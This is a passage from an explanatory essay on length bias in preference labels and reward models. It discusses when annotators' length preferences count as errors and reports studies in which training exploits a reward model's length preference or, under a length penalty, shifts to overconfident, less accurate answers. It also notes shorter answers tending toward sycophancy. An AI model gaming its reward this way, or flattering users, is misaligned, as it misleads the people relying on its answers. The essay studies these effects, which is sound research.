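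An expert might be a jeweler, who can check whether the longer answer gets its facts right, for instance that silver tarnishes and many gold alloys don't. The jeweler may also know what buyers tend to forget, such as looking at what the recipient already wears. If only the longer answer mentions this, the jeweler has a reason to prefer it. But a jeweler can't tell from knowing about jewelry how much a stranger wants to read about it, and may enjoy the subject more than most customers do.

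Informed reflection would reveal some mistakes. We could ask the 60 who preferred the longer answer to read all 356 words and write down what they would do next. Perhaps 12 would realize they had skimmed a list of obvious points and switch to the shorter answer. Perhaps 5 of the other 40 would notice that "it depends" hadn't helped them and switch to the longer one. That gives 17 errors by the annotators' own standards, but the annotators would still be split, with 53 preferring the longer answer and 47 the shorter.

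We could also measure outcomes by randomly giving gift buyers one of the two answers and checking how many recipients were wearing the necklace six months later. The longer answer might do better because it reminds buyers to think about the recipient, or worse if buyers stop reading halfway through. Whatever the result, choosing this measure would mean deciding that the recipient's pleasure matters more than the buyer's time, and a buyer in a hurry could disagree.

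Labels can be wrong under any of the four standards, but which ones are wrong depends on the standard. Saying "60% of annotators were biased toward length" would hide that we had picked the first instruction as the standard.

### False answers and padding

One might object that this overcomplicates the question. An annotator who prefers a long answer that is false, or who misreads a short one, has made a mistake, and we can say so without a theory of norms.

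In most cases, calling a preference for a long answer an error does not require a contested value judgment. An annotator who chooses a 477-word solution with the wrong total over a 171-word solution with the right one has broken any sensible instructions. A mathematician would overrule them, they would probably change their mind on seeing the mistake, and a student who copied the answer would lose marks. Calling the choice an error still relies on a norm, but almost nobody rejects that norm. When a label is wrong by every plausible standard, we can call it an error without taking sides.

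The agreement breaks down when one answer is better in some respects and slightly wrong in others. If the 356-word answer about necklaces got one date in the history of silver wrong, a strict accuracy rule would favor the 53-word answer. Many people would still find the longer one more useful, even if they knew about the mistake.

The other objection is that nobody defends padding. Even people who like detail don't want repeated text, and the results of Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 doesn't rate answers higher for it either. So if annotators chose answers because of repeated text, we could safely call that an error.

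But "padding" means words that aren't worth reading, so the objection assumes we can tell which words those are. That is easy when paragraphs are identical. Fein and colleagues, however, produced their verbose solutions by asking for more explanation, more thorough steps and additional context, which someone who didn't understand a problem might also ask for. In the tutoring study, length was associated with worse understanding, but concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the researchers accounted for length. Whether a sentence is padding might depend on whether the student needs that step explained.

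A preference for short answers can be a mistake too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how a chatbot answers when it has been told that the user likes brevity. The table shows the median answer length and the shares of decision-critical and optional items kept.

| Model | Words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
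| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

The models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, but they still left out some information that users needed for their decisions. A user who asked for short answers would probably want to know this. If they compared two answers without noticing what the shorter one had left out, their label could be wrong by their own standard. A method that only looks for mistaken preferences for *long* answers would miss this error.

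### Correcting for length because training exploits it

A developer can have good reasons to correct for length even if every annotator was right. The reward model has to score answers that no annotator saw, and training pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores highly. If the reward model favors length, the chatbot may learn to add words rather than insight, because adding words is much easier.

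Suppose annotators compare answers of 100 to 300 words and choose the longer one 65% of the time when it has 100 more words. A reward model might learn that each 100 words is worth 0.62 points. At that rate, it would give a 1,000-word answer 4.3 more points than an equally good 300-word one and predict that people would choose it 99% of the time. But the annotators never saw 1,000-word answers and might hate them. In that case, their labels would still be correct, and the mistake would be in how the reward model generalized.

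Real reward models don't always continue in a straight line, as Zhao and colleagues' curve shows. Their other results still suggest that an uncorrected reward model can overshoot. They used several reward models to relabel preference data, then trained chatbots on it. With their correction, one chatbot's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174. GPT-4 judged the corrected chatbot's answers better than a fixed set of reference answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the uncorrected chatbot. These win rates are not adjusted for length, and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The shorter answers therefore seem to have been better even by GPT-4's standard, though we would need human judges to know whether annotators agreed.

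This argument for correction also depends on a norm, though only a modest one, that the finished chatbot should write answers people prefer. We can accept this norm without deciding whether people ought to like long answers.

Correcting for length can cause trouble of its own. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

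| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

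Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because suppressing one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another. Part of the explanation may be that admitting uncertainty takes words. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, leaving out a 12-token hedge saves about 1 point. Many reward models also score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The developer would have a chatbot that gives shorter but worse answers, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from the reward model scoring confident answers higher and how much from the chatbot having less room to work out an answer.

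Penalizing length could also encourage flattery. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Developers usually check a correction by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if we know the true quality of every answer in the set. Training moves the chatbot toward new answers, and the result depends on the chatbot's starting point. Their proof constructs four starting chatbots with the same corrected reward model and the same test scores.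 Training ends in success for one, and in contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection for the other three. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases like this one and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. This requires somebody to list the features that shouldn't matter. They acknowledge that anyone who targets a feature for correction declares it spurious, whether or not preference data could show that it is. Confidence is easy to declare spurious in trivia, where we can check the answers, but declaring length spurious in advice about necklaces is the same value judgment as before.

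A developer who wants to avoid that judgment could train two chatbots, one with the correction and one without, give annotators time to read answers from both, and ask which they prefer. If they prefer the corrected chatbot's answers, the correction has served their preferences better than their own labels did, and nobody has to call the labels wrong. If they still prefer the longer answers, the developer can shorten them anyway, perhaps to save money or because it thinks people read too much. But it would then be overruling the annotators, and it shouldn't describe that as removing noise.
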